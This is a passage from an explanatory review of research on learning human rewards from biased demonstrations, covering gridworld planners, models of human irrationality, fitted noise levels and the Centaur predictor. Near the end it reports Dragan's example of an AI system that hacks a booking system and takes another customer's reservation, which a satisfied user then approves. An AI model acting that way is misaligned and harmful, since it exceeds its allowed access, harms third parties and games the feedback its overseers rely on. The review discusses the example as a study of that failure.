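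The network may also be less of a limitation now than it was in 2019. In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the original architecture never reached the goal in 15×15 mazes when the shortest path was longer than 30 steps. They blamed this on the network making too few passes and using the same weights for every square, even though moving into a wall has a different result from moving across open floor. Their version calculates separate weights for each square from the map and can make thousands of passes. It solved nearly all mazes up to 35×35. In 100×100 mazes, it solved 89% of the longest routes, which took 1,200 to 1,800 steps.

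Shah and colleagues expected better planners to improve both of their algorithms, and this planner could plausibly remove much of the performance loss they measured. But Wang and colleagues trained it to copy shortest paths to a single known goal, and did not use it to imitate biased walkers or infer rewards. Their training method also needs the length of the shortest path, which an observer cannot calculate without knowing the walker's goal.

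### Better predictions, worthless rewards

To test how much Algorithm 2 depends on its optimal starting point, Shah and colleagues removed that starting point and trained the planner and rewards together from scratch. Average reward fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. When they trained the two in turn instead, it fell from 85.0% to −3.9%, so acting on the inferred rewards slightly harmed the demonstrator. Optimising a random reward function would also score about zero, because the grids contained good and bad squares in roughly equal measure.

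All 12 demonstrators have the same score, 2.6% with a margin of 3.7. Either the inferred rewards led to equally useless plans for every demonstrator, or there is an error in the code or the table. The scores for the version that trains in turn vary by demonstrator, from −8.7% to −0.8%, and support the same conclusion.

The researchers also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions after they moved the walls but not the rewards. The jointly trained version without the optimal start was the most accurate for all 12 demonstrators, with accuracy between 62% and 73%, compared with 56% to 64% for Algorithm 2. The exact planner predicted only 26% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, not much better than picking one of the five at random, yet it recovered 98.1% of the reward. Shah and colleagues note that high accuracy is difficult because several actions are often equally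 good, but this applies to every method, so it doesn't explain why the exact planner was so far behind.

This is the no-free-lunch result in practice. The error score only measures whether the planner and the rewards *together* reproduce the behaviour. When both are free to change, a high number on the reward map need not mean that the walker wants to be there. The map can be any encoding that the network has learned to turn into the right moves. A perfect planner that treats the map's numbers as actual rewards then goes to the wrong places.

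The sign flip alone does not explain these scores, so training seems to have found one of the many other false explanations. If it had learned a planner that minimises reward, along with the negative of the true reward, a perfect planner given that reward would go to the worst squares and score far below zero. If some of the 10 runs had found the true reward and others its opposite, the average could be near zero, but the scores would vary much more between runs than a margin of 3.7 suggests. Testing the learned model's predictions on new grids would not have exposed the problem, because they were better than those of the methods that recovered most of the reward.

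## How far do the results reach beyond simulated gridworlds?

Simulated agents, not people, produced all the behaviour in these experiments. Shah and colleagues call this a core limitation, although they think simulation was a sensible place to start, partly because thousands of demonstrations are hard to collect from people. Other researchers often make the same choice. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review which found that, of the algorithms for learning from human preferences proposed between 2012 and 2024, fewer than half had been tested on anyone but their authors.

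### What the simulation made easier

The simulated agents probably suited the network unusually well, because Shah and colleagues created all five biases by editing value iteration, the procedure the network is designed to imitate. Real people may follow habits or copy their neighbours, and the network may represent such behaviour badly.

The walkers' false beliefs were also simple. Every grid had the same rules for slipping, so an overconfident walker made the same error everywhere. Shah conceded to Filan that this differs from a person looking at a scene and misreading it. Someone who wrongly thinks that one bridge is closed will take a detour only there. A network that learns a single distortion for all grids would probably assign the bridge a low reward, as if the person disliked it.

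Algorithm 1 would fail on someone who is impatient about money but patient about gardening, because the bias it learned from the tasks with known rewards would be wrong for the others. People also change with practice, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier work on learning people's errors assumes a fixed policy.

The score depended mostly on finding the single best square, so a high score is weak evidence of how the method would do on tasks where people weigh many goals against each other. We also can't tell whether a larger network or longer training would remove Algorithm 2's protection against the sign flip, because Shah had no compelling explanation for that protection.

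### Is a rough model of the person good enough?

Dragan and other colleagues later studied how much a better model of the person helps reward inference, without using a neural planner. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of departure from perfect planning. They used 20 small random decision problems, a 5×5 icy grid and a driving task. In the random problems, the observer calculated the exact probability of each of 64 candidate reward functions.

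The error score was minus the natural logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the true reward. If all 64 candidates start out equally likely, an observer who has seen nothing scores log 64 = 4.16. One who watches the person and then gives the true reward a probability of 0.1% scores 6.9, which is worse than not watching at all. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as merely noisy could produce errors this large. In their example, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality sees a myopic person walk to a small prize nearby and concludes that the large, distant one can't be worth much more.

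When the observer had the right model, however, seven of the eight departures from perfect planning could reveal more about the reward than perfect planning did. A perfect planner often behaves the same way under different rewards. For example, it always takes the better of two actions, whether they are worth 2 and 0 or 4 and 0. A Boltzmann-rational person takes the better one 88% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second, so repeated choices show how strong the preference is.

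The driving task had four candidate rewards, so an observer who has seen no driving scores log 4 = 1.386, where lower is better. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all four rewards, and watching them lowered the score only to 1.383. Drivers who planned three steps ahead overtook by leaving the road if they cared enough about speed, and watching them lowered the score to 0.690. This advantage appeared only at some strengths of each bias, and many other settings made inference worse.

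Exploiting a bias in this way takes a precise model of it, but a rough model was often enough to beat the noise assumption. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually still helped, as did a model with the wrong form of myopia. Chan and colleagues, whose own results show how large the benefit could be, thought it had been very limited in the 2019 experiments because the neural planner was brittle.

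Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that a small error in the model of human behavior can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. When actions vary continuously, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but differs at the actions in the data set. The squared error in the inferred reward then exceeds half of its largest possible value.

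Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely. Under an extra condition, they prove a reassuring bound:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

Here θ* stands for the numbers that define the true reward, and θ̃ for the inferred ones. π* is the person's policy, and π̃ is the policy the model predicts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are. Halving the model's error halves the bound on the reward error. The constant c comes from the condition, which is roughly that making chocolate more rewarding never turns someone who prefers chocolate towards vanilla. Many natural biases satisfied this condition in the experiments, but a simple navigation task violates it.

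The bound compares the person's behaviour with what the model predicts *when given the true reward*, so it doesn't conflict with the 2019 result in which the best predictor inferred worthless rewards. That network predicted well using its own false reward map, which doesn't mean it would predict well using the true one. An observer who doesn't know the true reward can't calculate the model's error, so can't use the bound to check an inference.

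Hong and colleagues also used human data, from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the pooled games, then mixed this imitation into a near-optimal model of the player. The more of the imitation they mixed in, the more accurately they inferred where the player wanted to land. This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, and the imitation network stood in for the "true human".

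*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a related guarantee. If a reward close to the true one explains the person's behaviour in every environment, then acting on the learned reward in new environments works about as well as the person's own behaviour. Temptation would often violate this condition, because its effect depends on which prizes lie along the way. The guarantee also doesn't extend to outperforming the person, which was Christiano's reason for wanting a model of mistakes.

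### How much can the noise level absorb?

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) kept the Boltzmann model and learned only its rationality parameter, β, which is much simpler than learning a whole planner. As in Algorithm 1, the observer learns β from tasks with known rewards.

In simulation, fitting β worked better than fixing it at 1 for people who were myopic or who cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with optimism, the tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Optimism was the most informative bias in Chan and colleagues' random problems when the observer modelled it correctly, so adjusting the noise level can miss a lot of information. Even where fitting β helped, knowing the actual bias often worked much better. With extreme myopia, Boltzmann models fitted the behaviour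 closely, but many different rewards fitted it about equally well.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone picks an action worth 2 less than the alternative. With β = 1, the model gives that choice a probability of 12%. With β = 5, the probability is about one in 22,000, so a single slip almost rules out the true reward. Underestimating β mainly makes the observer slower to reach a conclusion.

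Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved inference from the demonstrations and made it no worse for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The study is very small, but it applies the idea behind Assumption 2b to real people. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* extends the idea by adjusting β for each response, so developers can give less weight to a biased answer without discarding every answer to a question that invites bias.

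All three of these Berkeley studies support using better models of people, though none requires a perfect model. They disagree about the usual noise assumption. Chan and colleagues conclude that researchers should probably stop assuming rationality, while Ghosal and colleagues found that a noise model with a fitted β remains useful for several biases. Part of the disagreement may arise because Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 in their comparison, and setting β too high does more damage than setting it too low. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different tasks and rewards.

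### Learning rewards without a planner

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) returned to the 2019 gridworlds and dropped the planner. They trained an image-processing network to output the reward map directly from a demonstrator's policy. They used 5,000 grids with known rewards for training and another 2,000 to select the best version. Over 30 trials, the network came close to the maximum score for all 12 demonstrators and matched or beat Algorithm 1 on every one.

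This undermines the 2019 conclusion that the drawbacks of learning from data outweigh its benefits. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that Algorithm 1 suffers because it must first approximate the walker's planning and then work backwards through that approximation. Their network avoids both steps. The benchmark may also have helped it, since the training and test rewards came from the same generator. The network can learn what a typical reward map looks like, whereas Algorithm 1 allows any map. Some of the network's advantage could disappear if people's rewards were unlike those in training.

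The method also worked on a simulated robot arm. In one test, the demonstrator circled a point on the opposite side from the real goal, and known rewards let the learner correct for this reversal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards got 93% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 96% for one trained on the true rewards.

The method needs a lot of data, though. On a harder task, in which the robot had to pick up an object and move it, the figure was 78% with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 reward labels for each, but only 2% with 80 tasks and 100 labels for each. The method also assumes that people behave the same way in training and in use, so it keeps both Assumption 1 and Assumption 2b.

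### Would a better predictor of people solve the problem?

In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* on Centaur, a model that predicts human choices. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on 10.7 million choices made by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critical comment, acknowledges that Centaur predicted behaviour better than every specialised model. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that Centaur's accuracy carried over to tasks outside its training data.

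Centaur also reproduces human errors. In the two-step task, people do best if they consider where each first choice is likely to lead, but some repeat whatever was rewarded last time. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur matches the mix of strategies found in people, although it has no explicit mechanism for predicting where a first choice leads.

None of this separates people's goals from their errors. Centaur predicts a policy, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that even the complete policy doesn't determine the reward without further assumptions. Perfect predictions from Centaur would therefore not be enough to infer what people want.

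Centaur's training data could be more useful than its predictions. Experimenters often tell participants what earns points or money, so the data could supply the known rewards that Assumption 2b requires. Researchers have also used Centaur to refine simpler, interpretable models until they predict a task nearly as well. Those models might show where a bias enters, but someone would still have to decide which parts count as mistakes.

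*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that watching people's choices may not even reveal whether they are biased. Its simulated user repeatedly chooses between options like slot machines and learns from the results, while the observer sees only the choices. If a machine pays out 80% of the time but the user notices only half of the wins, the user behaves exactly like an unbiased person playing a machine that pays out 40% of the time. Shah and colleagues' observer could tell these two users apart, but only because it is assumed to know the true odds.

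Intervening can help identify a user's bias. If the observer makes a favourite machine fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias explains away the failures and keeps playing. The test doesn't identify the user who misses half of the wins, because that user sees the same run of failures as anyone else. It is still not known whether an observer can detect confirmation bias without intervening.

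### What Shah and Dragan came to think

By the time the paper appeared in 2019, Shah no longer thought AI systems would need a perfect account of human values before acting. He preferred systems that begin with an adequate understanding of what people want and keep learning. For near-term uses, he thought modelling specific biases would work better than learning them from scratch. He also expected better results from giving the learner more information, such as demonstrations ranked from worse to better.

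A year later, Shah told Filan that he was "not at all convinced" the paper would matter for aligning artificial general intelligence. He was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour alone and then optimising it perfectly would fail. He said an AI system asked to design a city should read about urban planning, survey the future residents and check its plans with the person who asked. Filan suggested that inferring goals from demonstrations might make up a fifth of this work, and Shah said he imagined much less. He still thought that a helpful assistant would have to account for human biases at some point.

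Dragan (2024) described a similar change of mind in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk she gave while working on AI safety at Google DeepMind. She used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it didn't know that people cared about it. By 2024, Google's Gemini model could recognise that people probably did, and she worried instead that developers could not extract this knowledge and make it the target of training.

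Developers instead train models on human feedback, which reintroduces systematic error. In one of Dragan's examples, a user asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the AI system hacks into the booking system and replaces another customer's reservation. The user sees only that they have a table, and approves. Dragan recommended that AI systems stay uncertain about what people want so that they don't read too much into coincidences in the feedback. She added that uncertainty does not help when the feedback is systematically biased.

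Asking a language model what people want seemed promising to Dragan. It might supply information that behaviour cannot, because language models learn from text in which people explain their goals and call some of their own actions mistakes. But when she asked a model whether it should give people a fake experience of happiness, it answered no if she requested an explanation and yes if she wanted only a yes or no. She said she had no idea what such models had and had not learned about human values.
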